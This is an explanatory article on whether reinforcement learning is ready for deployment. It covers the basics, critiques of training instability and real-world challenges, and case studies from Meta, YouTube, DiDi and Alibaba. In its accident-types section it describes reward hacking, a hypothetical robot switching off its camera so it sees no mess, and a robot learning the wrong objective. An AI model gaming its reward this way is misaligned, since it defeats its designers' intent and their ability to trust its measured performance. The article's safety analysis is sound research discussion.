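# Is reinforcement learning mature enough to deploy, given its dangers?

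## What reinforcement learning is, and what it means for it to be ready

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the designers give the system after each action. Engineers use RL to steer walking robots, run cooling systems, match taxis with passengers and shape the behaviour of language models. Researchers disagree about whether it is mature enough for uses where a mistake can hurt someone, such as driverless cars. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "reinforcement learning" covers several quite different ways of building a system, and "mature" can mean at least three things.

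### How a delivery robot learns

A delivery robot is a useful example. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot with powered wheels on its legs, built at ETH Zurich and sent on mock deliveries through Zurich and Seville.

The robot's *state* at any moment includes where it stands, how its body tilts, what the ground ahead looks like, and who is nearby. Its sensors detect only part of this. A child behind a parked van is part of the state even if no sensor detects the child. Two neural networks on the Zurich robot then choose an *action*. One sets a target velocity ten times a second, and the other turns that target into joint and wheel commands fifty times a second. Together they form the *policy*, the learned rule that turns what the system observes into an action.

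The *reward* is the score that determines which actions training favours. Lee and colleagues rewarded the robot for following the shortest path to its goal, and also trained it to keep energy use and motor effort low. The robot learned to drive on flat ground and step on stairs because that combination scored well, without anyone writing a rule for when to do each.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

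Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onward, each R is a reward, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The choice of γ can change which policy is best, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a wall blocks the direct way to a doorstep. Continuing towards the door earns 1 point for each of three steps and then nothing. Turning back to look for a staircase earns nothing for three steps and then 10 points for the delivery. With γ at 0.9, continuing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the detour is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should take the detour. With γ at 0.5, the values are 1.75 and 1.25, so the best policy is to go up to the wall and stay there. The real robot, facing a blocked path in one of its trials, reversed and followed the wall until it found the stairs.

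Many RL methods also learn a *value function*, V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], which is the average return when the system starts in state s and follows its policy from there. The foot of a staircase may earn no reward and still have a high value, because deliveries often follow. With a good estimate of value, the learning method can evaluate a move immediately, before the parcel has arrived or failed to arrive.

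The system learns which actions earn reward only by trying them, and trying actions whose results are uncertain is called *exploration*. In one simple scheme, the system usually takes the best action it has found so far and occasionally takes a random one. A bad choice does no harm in a simulator, but on a pavement it could drive a heavy machine into someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names driving and healthcare as fields where learning by live interaction is dangerous, and lists RL's dependence on such interaction among the biggest obstacles to its wide adoption.

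Engineers have two main ways to avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues used the more common one in robotics and trained both networks in simulation, on computer-generated terrain with stairs, narrow passages and moving obstacles. The drawback is the *simulation gap*, the difference between the simulator and the world in which the policy later acts. The alternative is *offline RL*, which learns a policy only from recorded decisions, without acting in the world during training. A delivery company might use years of logs from robots that people steered by remote control. But the logs contain only the results of the operators' own choices. If no operator ever cut across a building site, the data contain no information about what happens there, and the learned policy may wrongly rate the short cut highly. Levine and colleagues consider this mismatch between the recorded situations and those a new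 policy brings about to be one of the central difficulties of offline RL.

### What separates it from supervised learning

Most familiar machine learning is supervised, meaning the system studies examples that come with the right answer and learns to reproduce those answers. An RL system instead receives a reward, which indicates how well an action turned out but not whether another action would have done better.

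The larger difference is where the data come from. An image classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph it receives next. But when a robot mistakes a pushchair for a suitcase and rolls closer to it, everything its camera records afterwards depends on that move. Errors can therefore build on one another and carry the robot into situations that its training never covered. This also makes testing harder. Developers can score a new classifier on old photographs, but old driving logs are a much poorer guide to a new driving policy. If the new policy would have turned left where the old one turned right, the logs contain nothing about the street on the left.

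### Four ways RL reaches the world

The delivery robot could also keep learning after release. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that starts with offline RL and then keeps improving one shared policy from experience at work. It gives as a reason that robots in use run into rare failures their original training data did not cover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop, called collective experience learning, with up to 96 robots; on a multi-stage phone-packaging task it raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The risk is that the robots end up running a different policy from the one that was tested, and that a bad update reaches the whole fleet. A survey of statistical problems, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), places a stage of offline analysis between one deployment and the next, which would at least give engineers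 a chance to check for problems.

Lee and colleagues trained their networks beforehand and then ran them on the street. This is a frozen policy in *live control*, meaning that a learned policy chooses actions in the running system. Freezing the policy lets engineers release exactly what they tested, but the world can still change. Tall grass grew over one trail between the mapping of the area and the robot's run, and the robot stopped in front of it. The learning method itself doesn't provide any assurance either. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control engineering, compares families of methods by the guarantees they give about controller and machine running together. For model-free RL, which learns without a model of how the machine moves, it lists "none intrinsic". Any guarantee has to come from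 something engineers add around the policy. The Zurich team, for example, added a camera system that detects people and marks a half-metre zone around each of them as an obstacle.

In much commercial use, the learned part of the system does not make the final decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews confirmed deployments and finds that learned values often feed a conventional optimiser, which then picks the action. The ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers and passengers this way, and a system called BCOOLER controls cooling equipment the same way. The survey found no confirmed production system that gives unconstrained control to a policy from any of the main offline RL methods it considers. In one case such a method only tunes the settings of an existing bidding policy. With an optimiser in place, a bad value estimate leads to a poor choice among permitted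 actions, which usually means lost money, but the optimiser can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to specify. The survey excludes robotics, so its findings do not describe machines that move among people. The Zurich robot combines the two designs, with a shortest-path algorithm planning the route across town and learned networks deciding every movement along it.

Finally, a company can limit its use of RL to developing a product. For example, an RL program may arrange the components of a computer chip. It does all its exploration on a computer and produces a layout, which engineers check like any other. The program is not used after that. Language models fit this category less neatly because a model trained with RL keeps producing new outputs for its users, so checking it is more like checking a frozen policy than checking a chip layout.

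People arguing about whether reinforcement learning is safe to deploy can easily have different uses in mind. One person may be thinking of a chip layout, and another of a fleet of vehicles that retrains itself on the street. Both uses rely on the same algorithm, but they have very little risk in common.

### Three tests of readiness

Existing maturity scales mostly record how far a technology has progressed from simulation towards commercial use. The scale in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) runs from level 0, simulation only, through laboratory trials and controlled real-world settings to level 5, a commercial or industrial product. Delivery robots are moving up this scale. *Amazon buys ETH robotics spinout Rivr* (Nugent, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Amazon bought Rivr, which makes stair-climbing delivery robots and spun out of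 the same ETH laboratory. The purchase is good evidence that Amazon sees a business in these robots, but it doesn't show how often one would hit a pedestrian.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) grades the evidence instead. Level 0 is a single reward curve from one environment. Level 3 requires a safety filter and logs from "shadow mode", in which the policy proposes actions while the existing controller stays in control. Level 4 adds human oversight and a way to roll the system back. Bista puts many research papers at level 1 and thinks serious industrial systems should reach level 3 before anyone calls them relevant to deployment. This is closer to what a regulator or a hospital would want to know, but a single scale still hides that a system can do well in one respect and badly in another, which three separate tests would show.

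A policy passes the *performance test* if it does the task better than the incumbent, meaning the existing controller, rule or human practice that it would replace or adjust. The choice of comparison matters a good deal. In the economics survey, changes measured against a live control ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and historical backtests ranged from tens of percent to more than a hundred percent. This gap is a reason to check whether a reported gain came from a live comparison, a simulation or a backtest. It doesn't measure how much simulators overstate a policy's performance, because the results come from different systems doing different jobs.

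A system passes the *evidence test* if its makers can show that superiority before release. Many fields have little evidence to draw on. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real-world deployment in its area, and fewer still that examine what goes wrong when a policy is moved out of the simulator.

A policy passes the *damage test* if its mistakes are bounded and reversible. A 98.3% success rate at packing phones means roughly one failure in sixty, which someone can fix by repacking the phone. A delivery business with the same failure rate at road crossings would have to close within a week.

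The Zurich robot passes the performance test, at least against one incumbent. The team built a simulated copy of a real site with a staircase and a wall, then ran their learned navigation network and a conventional planner ten times each, using the same learned walking controller for both. Only the learned network got through without collisions. It reacted in about a third of a millisecond, while the planner sometimes took more than a second to update its route. The network occasionally got stuck after its memory of visited places filled up. The planner was designed for ordinary legged robots, which are slower, and nobody tested a human courier on the same course.

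Outdoors, the robot covered 8.3 kilometres in one Zurich district with little human help. One reason Lee and colleagues stepped in was that children were in its path. They thought the robot would most likely have steered around them, as it did around adults, but stopped it anyway. They were right to, because the system passes the performance test but fails the evidence test. Ten clean runs cannot rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, a collision rate as high as 26% per run, because at that rate ten runs in a row would still be clean about one time in twenty. The simulated course also tested stairs and a wall, which gives little evidence of how a policy copes with a child who changes direction.

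How the robot does on the damage test depends on the mistake. When the grass blocked the trail, the robot halted and a person told it to plan another route. When it lost track of its position in long corridors, it avoided obstacles but could not reach its goal. A collision with a child can't be undone like that, and the safeguard in these trials was a person ready to press stop. A commercial fleet without a person watching each robot would need another safeguard.

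Some researchers conclude that RL is not ready for uses where mistakes injure people. Others think it is ready within narrow limits, where a conventional system constrains what the policy can do. A third group argues that it has already been shown to work in physical machines. They disagree about whether a reward can describe safe behaviour, whether tests predict behaviour after release, whether safeguards can contain a learned policy, and how much evidence of safety is enough.

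## The case that reinforcement learning is not ready

The best-known warnings against deploying RL come from people who build it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google, described telling people that RL couldn't solve their problem, and thought this answer was right "at least 70% of the time". The complaint was about deep RL, in which a neural network represents the policy, as it does in the Zurich delivery robot. Irpan expected deep RL to work eventually, and most of the other critics do too. They argue against relying on it now for two reasons. RL succeeds where experience is easy to collect and the score is clear, but few real systems offer both. The method also does nothing to limit how badly a policy can fail.

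### Training that depends on luck

Irpan's simplest example is a simulated pendulum. The policy observes three numbers, controls one (the torque), and earns more reward the closer the pendulum comes to upright. Irpan trained it ten times with the same code and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. Seven runs worked and three failed. In supervised learning, a failure rate like that would almost certainly mean there was a bug. In RL, the cause could be a bug, a bad setting or bad luck, and the developer has no quick way to tell which.

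In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a popular algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark with a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. According to a statistical test, a gap as large as the one they found had a 0.16% probability of arising by chance, even though only the seeds differed. Irpan points out that getting such a split takes careful selection. But a researcher who labeled the groups as two different algorithms could have published one as an improvement on the other. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep RL paper Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

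Other details that papers often leave out mattered as much. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, three public versions of TRPO with the same network size scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. With another algorithm, PPO, using a larger policy network lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180.

Variation between training runs is a bigger problem for research than for deployment. A company releases only one policy, so it can train thirty, test them all and keep the best. It should then test that one again, because the top score out of thirty is partly luck. The problem returns when the company retrains, because the new version may behave differently and the old version's safety record is weak evidence about it.

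### Nine differences between a benchmark and a machine

Even an algorithm that trained reliably would still have to work outside the simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), by three researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind, lists nine problems that an RL system has to overcome there.

Three of the problems are about data. First, engineers often have to train the initial policy from the logs of an older controller, and the system's owners may refuse access until that policy reaches some minimum performance. Second, learning on the live system is slow. A drug treatment can take months to show its effect, and engineers often have only one machine, so they can't run many copies in parallel. Irpan reports that Rainbow, one of the most efficient algorithms of the time, took about 83 hours of play to reach human-level scores on a typical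 Atari game, which most people pick up within minutes. Third, there are many things to observe and control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that the number alone can be a poor guide to difficulty, since millions of related actions are easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones.

Two more concern safety. Researchers usually write safety limits as a constrained problem:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k

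Here R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns, Cₖ(π) is its cost under constraint k (minutes above a temperature limit, for example), and Vₖ is the highest cost the operators will accept. If Vₖ is above zero, a policy can satisfy the formula and still sometimes break the limit. Somebody also has to write the constraints down, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take them for granted. Logs help little because they contain few violations. Some systems have a watchdog, a fallback controller that takes over when the policy breaks a limit, but the researchers think designers should not rely on it.

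The other safety problem is choosing the reward. Real goals conflict, and owners often discover what else they wanted only after training has improved one measure at the expense of another. An average reward also hides which cases go badly, which matters to a factory that needs a policy to work on every robot.

Another three problems involve delay and missing information. No sensor measures the wear in a motor or the build-up inside a pipe, so the same command can have different effects from one month to the next. The policy must choose actions fast enough to keep up with the machine, sometimes within milliseconds. Sensor readings, motor responses and rewards may all be delayed. A recommender system, for example, can wait weeks for feedback on whether a user liked a suggestion.

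The last problem is that a reinforcement learning controller's decisions are hard to explain. Operators want to know what a controller is likely to do before they let it run a plant, and they need to trace the cause when it makes a mistake.

Several of these problems would also affect a hand-written controller. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues were more worried that researchers had studied them one at a time, when many real systems have all of them to some degree.

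### What happened when the problems came together

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) then tested these challenges in combination. They trained two of the strongest algorithms for simulated control, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each training run lasted 30,000 episodes, and the team used five seeds. They built every challenge into the simulator except explanation, which they had no objective way to score.

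The researchers delayed actions, observations or rewards by a set number of time steps. They made the policy repeat each action to imitate a slow computer. They also added random noise, froze sensors at their last reading or cut them out, padded the observations with meaningless numbers, and changed physical properties, such as the length of the pole, between episodes.

Some challenges did little damage alone. The meaningless numbers mostly slowed learning, and rewards could arrive dozens of steps late without much loss, except on the humanoid task. Much shorter delays in observations or actions hurt performance. When the team trained D4PG in the unaltered simulator and then changed the machine's body or the friction, the policy often failed completely. D4PG learned nothing useful from logs. An algorithm designed to learn from logs did reasonably well on the walker and the four-legged robot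 but not on the other two tasks.

For safety, the team blended two rewards:

r = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of constraints satisfied

Raising α from 0 soon reduced the violations. Raising it too far ruined performance on the task.

Then they combined the challenges. In the "easy" combination, observations and actions arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, sensors had a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a step, and there was a little noise. Each of these alone had left scores close to the best. The table gives D4PG's average scores out of 1,000.

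| Task | No challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did even worse on the humanoid, where its score fell from 788 to about 1 in the easy version. These drops are far too large to be due to variation between random seeds.

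The experiment is good evidence that solving each problem separately does not solve them together. It is weaker evidence about any particular product, because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used what they call a naive learner, with no features designed for these conditions. An engineer who knew that observations arrived three steps late would at least give the policy a memory of its recent actions. But the combined test left out safety constraints and conflicting goals, which a real humanoid would also face.

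### Five kinds of accident

A policy can score well and still do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind, but the system they built for it produced harmful, unexpected results. It illustrates five sources of accidents with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Designers may get the objective wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, an example of a *side effect*. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything in an office that the robot shouldn't break. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

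Designers may also know what they want but be unable to check it often enough, a problem called *scalable oversight*. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but set aside a lost phone. Nobody can inspect every decision like this during training, so the designers reward something easier to measure, such as the absence of visible dirt, and the robot may learn to throw away the phone.

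Learning can go wrong even with the right objective. A cleaning robot may benefit from experimenting with mops, but it could put a wet one into an electrical socket. Preventing such dangerous experiments is the problem of *safe exploration*. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may also use the same harsh chemicals in an office. This is an example of *distributional shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and use. Such a shift is especially dangerous because a learned system can be badly wrong and highly confident at the same time.

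These objections to deployment are strongest when the system acts directly rather than through a person. Amodei and colleagues note that a program that only makes recommendations has limited power to do harm, while one that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it. They accept that engineers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but doubt that this would be enough for a power grid, where designers are unlikely to foresee every failure.

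"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a research agenda, and it says AI is likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial. Its cleaning robot is fictional, so the example doesn't show how often such accidents happen. But the five problems suggest good questions for a buyer to ask, such as what a company's robot does on an unfamiliar floor. If the company can't answer, it hasn't finished testing the robot.

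### Which complaints have aged

All of these criticisms date from 2016 to 2020. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems it raised. Some needed less data, some learned from logs, and some learned from people's preferences instead of a written reward. These were real advances, but Tessler credits different methods with solving different problems, and the 2020 experiments give reason to ask whether the solutions work together.

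The objection that reinforcement learning needs too much data has weakened most. In their October 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues still call the main model-free methods "extremely data hungry", but they also describe engineers training policies in massively parallel simulation and moving them to hardware without further training. They cite drone racing and four-legged walking among the successes. Where a good simulator exists, running millions of attempts is now mostly a matter of paying for computing. Hospitals don't benefit from this because they have no faithful simulator of their patients.

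Fleets of robots can now pool their experience, which also weakens the assumption that there is only one machine to learn from. In 2018, Irpan could find only two production uses of deep RL, both at Google. The confirmed deployments in ride-hailing and cooling make that count out of date.

Sensitivity to seeds is harder to judge. Simulation that takes little compute lets a team run more seeds, but it doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Outsiders also still struggle to check results. Schoellig and colleagues counted 182 papers from ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control, not all of them about RL, and found that only 38 had public code.

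The complaint that reinforcement learning lacks guarantees has held up best. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic", which follows from how the method treats its own errors. A Gaussian process, by contrast, is a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. If it predicts that a robot arm will stop 10 centimetres from a wall, give or take 3, the controller can allow for the 3, and engineers can prove that the arm will stay clear with some stated probability. Model-free RL makes no such predictions, so it gives the controller no margin of error to work with. The tutorial's comparison table describes its errors as "not modelled explicitly".

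The "none intrinsic" verdict does not cover all of RL, since the table lists several guarantees for model-based RL, which learns to predict the machine's motion. The other methods' guarantees also depend on assumptions. According to the table, one of these methods, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident when its equations have the wrong form. A policy without a proof is not necessarily dangerous. Nobody can prove that a human driver will brake in time, and insurers rely on accident records instead. But without a proof, all the evidence for an RL policy has to come from testing it and from whatever engineers build around it.

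### Harm from policies that work

Better engineering would not answer every objection, because systems that do what their owners want could still cause harm. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) discusses this harm among the possible effects of widespread deep RL.

One worry is that reinforcement learning is hard to supervise. Many rules for AI assume that a person can review each decision, as a doctor can review a suggested diagnosis. But a system that adjusts a building's energy use may make so many small decisions that nobody could usefully check them, even afterwards. If it also keeps learning, it will already have changed by the time people review its decisions.

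Another concern is whose interests the reward serves. A social media company can raise engagement by showing people things they enjoy or things that anger them, and a reward based on engagement counts both as success. Systems that learn continuously also give companies and cities a reason to collect more data about people. Whittlestone and colleagues add the risks of misuse, such as learning which false messages persuade which readers, and of losing manual jobs that earlier forecasts had treated as safe from automation.

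Most of this was forecast, and much of it would apply to any effective way of optimising a number. Companies can target advertisements without RL, for example. One prediction is more specific and fits what has since happened in robotics. Whittlestone and colleagues expected better simulators to let companies train in private and release a finished system, giving the public fewer warning signs. Simulators make exploration safer, but they also make it harder for outsiders to see. This is an argument for disclosure rules, because a better algorithm would not make training more visible.

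### What freezing the policy solves

The most intuitive objection to RL is that a system has to make a mistake to learn not to make it. Whittlestone and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, which can't be allowed to learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them. The usual reply is to let the policy make its mistakes in a simulator and freeze it before release. This is a good reply because it removes the risk of exploration on the street, but it does much less to answer the other objections, many of which are not specific to RL.

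| Objection | What it applies to | After freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous exploration | Systems that learn by acting | Gone during use |
| Incomplete or gameable objective | Anything optimised for a score | Remains |
| Too few human checks in training | Any learned system, but harder in RL | Remains |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Any learned system, but harder in RL | Remains, and the policy cannot adapt |
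| Delays and hidden information | Any controller | Remains |
| Results that vary with the seed | Mainly deep RL | Returns with each retraining |
| No intrinsic guarantee | Model-free RL, among others | Remains |
| Decisions nobody can explain | Any large neural network | Remains |

Unfamiliar conditions are harder in RL because one mistake can lead to the next, as with the robot and the pushchair.

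Whittlestone and colleagues thought that frozen policies would suit only "strictly regulated, static environments", such as a factory line that always handles the same part. The Zurich robot's frozen networks worked on city streets, which is strong evidence against this. But a frozen policy keeps its faults. If it misjudges a certain kind of kerb, every robot in the fleet will do the same until engineers replace the policy, and the replacement will need testing from the beginning.

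Freezing a system also leaves the problem of verifying that it is safe. In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues reported wide agreement that adequate methods for this did not exist, even for frozen systems. Engineers still have to decide which situations to test and how many failures they can accept.

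## The case that it is ready within narrow limits

Some companies have avoided many of these problems by giving RL only a small job. A conventional system keeps running, a learned component adjusts one part of it, and engineers compare the new version with the old one in live use. On this view, a policy without guarantees can still be ready for release if the surrounding system limits the harm its mistakes can do. Chapter 18 of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* is the best collection of evidence, and it separates systems that have run in live use from those that have only done well in simulations or on old data.

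### Which deployments count

Claims about RL in industry often mix results from live deployments with results from offline tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) reports energy savings of up to 22% from adjusting electricity use to the needs of the grid, but it doesn't separate results in operating buildings from simulated ones. The economics survey accepts a case as a production deployment only if documents show what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how engineers measured its effect. Many papers labelled "real-world" fail this test because they report only results from simulators or historical data. A 2006 share-trading study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues also fails, because they trained and tested their policy on a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq records rather than in live trading.

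Reinforcement learning has few confirmed uses. Companies have used it to recommend videos and products, decide which notifications to send, bid for advertising, match drivers with passengers, set prices, restock warehouses and compress video. A trial has also used it in the cooling systems of two sites.

The survey also lists AlphaChip, which Google has used to lay out several generations of its AI chips, but treats it as a different kind of evidence. AlphaChip places one component at a time and receives a single reward for the finished layout. Its record is good evidence that RL can produce designs, but it doesn't show whether RL can control live systems.

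Even the live systems vary greatly in how much they leave to learning, from a handful of settings in a formula at Meta to the size of every restocking order at Alibaba.

### Better settings for an old formula

Meta runs programs that bid for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. Each program has to spread a fixed budget over a campaign that may enter thousands of auctions a minute. Advertisers want to understand how a program spends their money, so Meta used a formula that people could read. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, kept the formula and used RL to find better settings for it. They illustrate the idea with a simple controller:

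new bid = last bid + Kₚ × error + Kᵢ × sum of all errors so far

The error might be the gap between the share of the budget already spent and the share of opportunities already past. A campaign that has spent 60% of its money after 40% of its opportunities is 20 percentage points ahead of schedule and should bid less. Kₚ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present gap, and Kᵢ sets how strongly it reacts to the gap accumulated over time. Meta's actual formula is different and has a couple of dozen settings.

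To learn what happens when bids change, the team first spent two weeks adding small random changes, with a standard deviation of 5%, to the existing formula's bids on a fraction of live traffic. This exploration reduced performance by about half a percent. They then trained offline on logs of roughly 200,000 campaigns. A neural network estimated the long-run value of each bid, and the training program used those estimates to adjust the formula's settings. The method, conservative Q-learning, deliberately lowers the estimated value of bids outside the logs, because training might otherwise favour an unfamiliar bid whose value the network had overestimated. After training, the team discarded the network and installed only the new settings.

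Korenkevych and colleagues considered it unsafe to run an under-trained policy on even a small share of traffic, because at some production scales a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

According to the economics survey, Meta ran two week-long live tests, each covering about fifty billion ad impressions. The new settings improved the company's performance measure by 0.17% in one test (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and 0.16% in the other (0.03% to 0.27%). The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

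This design also removes the critics' objection that nobody can explain the decisions of a large neural network, because Meta's engineers can read the formula. They can also undo the change by restoring the old numbers, but they give up any strategy that the formula can't express.

### One number for each frame

In video compression the learned part has more freedom, because it makes a new decision for every frame. DeepMind adapted MuZero, an algorithm that mastered chess and Go, to work inside VP9, a widely used program for compressing video. How heavily VP9 compresses each frame depends on a number from 0 to 255, and lower numbers give a better picture but use more data. The adapted version, MuZero-RC, chooses that number, and VP9 does everything else.

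Deciding how much data to give each video frame suits RL because each decision affects the rest. If a clip opens with someone talking and ends with a sports highlight, data spent on the opening are not available for the ending. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, compared the learned policy with VP9's standard method on 3,062 five-second clips. Their best version needed 6.28% less data for the same quality.

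That figure depends on how one measures quality. The 6.28% saving was measured using a score based on the error in each pixel, the same score that training rewarded. On VMAF, a measure of how good the picture looks to people, the saving was 1.88%.

Each clip also had a target size. The standard method exceeded it in 64% of cases, and the learned policy in about 16%. Overshoots of more than 5% fell from about 6% of cases to about 2%. Neither method always stayed within the target, but video services can tolerate that because a small overshoot does little harm.

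DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. The saving in the laboratory was 6.28%, but the live videos were a different mix, so the difference doesn't reliably show how much worse the policy performed in production. There was little difference between simulation and production because the team trained the policy with the real VP9 software, which behaves the same way on a research computer. Robot designers can't train this way because they can't reproduce a street exactly on a computer.

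At worst, this policy makes a video blurry or too large, because VP9 produces a playable file whatever number the policy picks. Anton Zhernov, one of its developers, told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world".

### Learned values in a matching problem

DiDi's dispatcher affects people more directly, because it helps determine what drivers earn. Every two seconds it collects the open requests and idle drivers in a city and pairs them. A purely short-sighted dispatcher would minimise the distance to each pick-up, even if that left a busy district without cars a few minutes later. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, added a learned estimate of how much a driver can expect to earn from each location onwards. In simplified form, the system scores each possible pairing like this:

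score = chance the trip goes ahead × (fare + γ × value of destination − value of current location)

Suppose, with invented figures, that γ is 0.9 and a driver waits at a spot worth 25. One passenger offers a fare of 10 to a suburb worth 20, and another offers 8 to a station worth 30. If both trips are certain to go ahead, the suburb trip scores 10 + 18 − 25 = 3 and the station trip scores 8 + 27 − 25 = 10. The lower fare is the better choice because the driver is likely to find another passenger at the station. The real system also rescales each term and subtracts a penalty for things like a long drive to the pick-up. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the highest total score.

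Unlike the Zurich robot, this system keeps learning while it works, updating its table of location values every ten seconds. Only the table can change, so the design is less risky than it sounds. A bad value might send too many drivers to the wrong district, but the matching algorithm still pairs each of them with a real request. The developers also limited how much the system relied on values it had barely begun to learn. In the settings they tuned for one city, the weight on location values rose from 0.24 at the start of the day to 0.81 at the end, with the fare making up the rest.

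DiDi tested the new dispatcher in five cities for two weeks, switching each whole city between the new method and the old one every three hours. Had it split the drivers into two groups instead, both would have competed for the same passengers. Driver income rose by 1.342% on average, weighted by the number of requests. It rose by 1.977% in the most populous city but fell by 0.739% in one of the smaller ones. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip also fell in the two smallest cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that short-sighted matching already works well where there are few drivers and passengers.

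The test has some weaknesses. It used a limited version of the method, and the team gave no margins of error for the city results. It also switched dispatchers every three hours, so drivers whom the new dispatcher had placed well were still there when the old one took over. This may make the gain look smaller than it is.

After the trial, DiDi made the method its main dispatcher in one large city. Based on a comparison with other cities, one of the company's main business measures improved there by an estimated 5.35%. This is weaker evidence than the trial, since results in different cities can diverge for reasons unrelated to dispatching.

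The drivers' results also suggest that a mistake may not be fully reversible. DiDi could switch the method off in the city where income fell and lose very little, but the drivers there had still earned less for part of those two weeks.

### How large the learned part can become

*DeepStock* stretches the idea of a small part furthest. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe how Alibaba uses RL to restock the goods it sells on its shopping site Tmall. By October 2025 the policy handled every one of those products, which meant over a million combinations of product and warehouse. The conventional element is a rule from inventory theory called base stock:

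order = target level − stock on hand and on its way (or zero, if that is negative)

The neural network sets the target by weighting five quantities: recent sales, longer-term sales, near and distant sales forecasts, and a constant. The formula makes a large order unlikely when a warehouse already has plenty of stock, and orders tend to rise with forecasts.

This structure helps with the tuning problems that Irpan and Henderson's team described. One training run at Alibaba's scale takes about 24 hours. After ten runs with different settings, the Alibaba team tested the policies on later sales records. Without the two rules, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher than with both, and stock was held about six days longer. Adding the rules took the same learning algorithm from far worse than Alibaba's alternative to better than it.

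But the formula doesn't limit what the policy can do, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a network could in principle learn to undo it and order any quantity. The formula gives training a good starting point but doesn't protect against a target that is badly wrong. In Meta's case, by contrast, the network never reaches production, and in DiDi's a separate algorithm makes the final choice. DeepStock's job is narrow because later orders can correct its mistakes, so if it orders too many kettles, Alibaba can order fewer next week.

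The evidence for its benefits comes in three parts of uneven quality. In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on a tenth of its imported products. Relative to the other imports, these products' share of days out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points, and their time in storage fell by 9.53 days. These results are the least reliable of the three, though they look the best, because the company picked products that were already doing badly, and such products tend to improve anyway.

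In April 2025 it extended the policy to all imports and 87% of domestic products. That left too few products for a fair comparison, so the team simulated what the old methods would have done with that month's actual delivery times. On this estimate, the new policy cut storage time by one day for imports and two days for domestic goods, with no noticeable change in shortages. The old methods included earlier RL systems, so this was partly a comparison of new RL with old.

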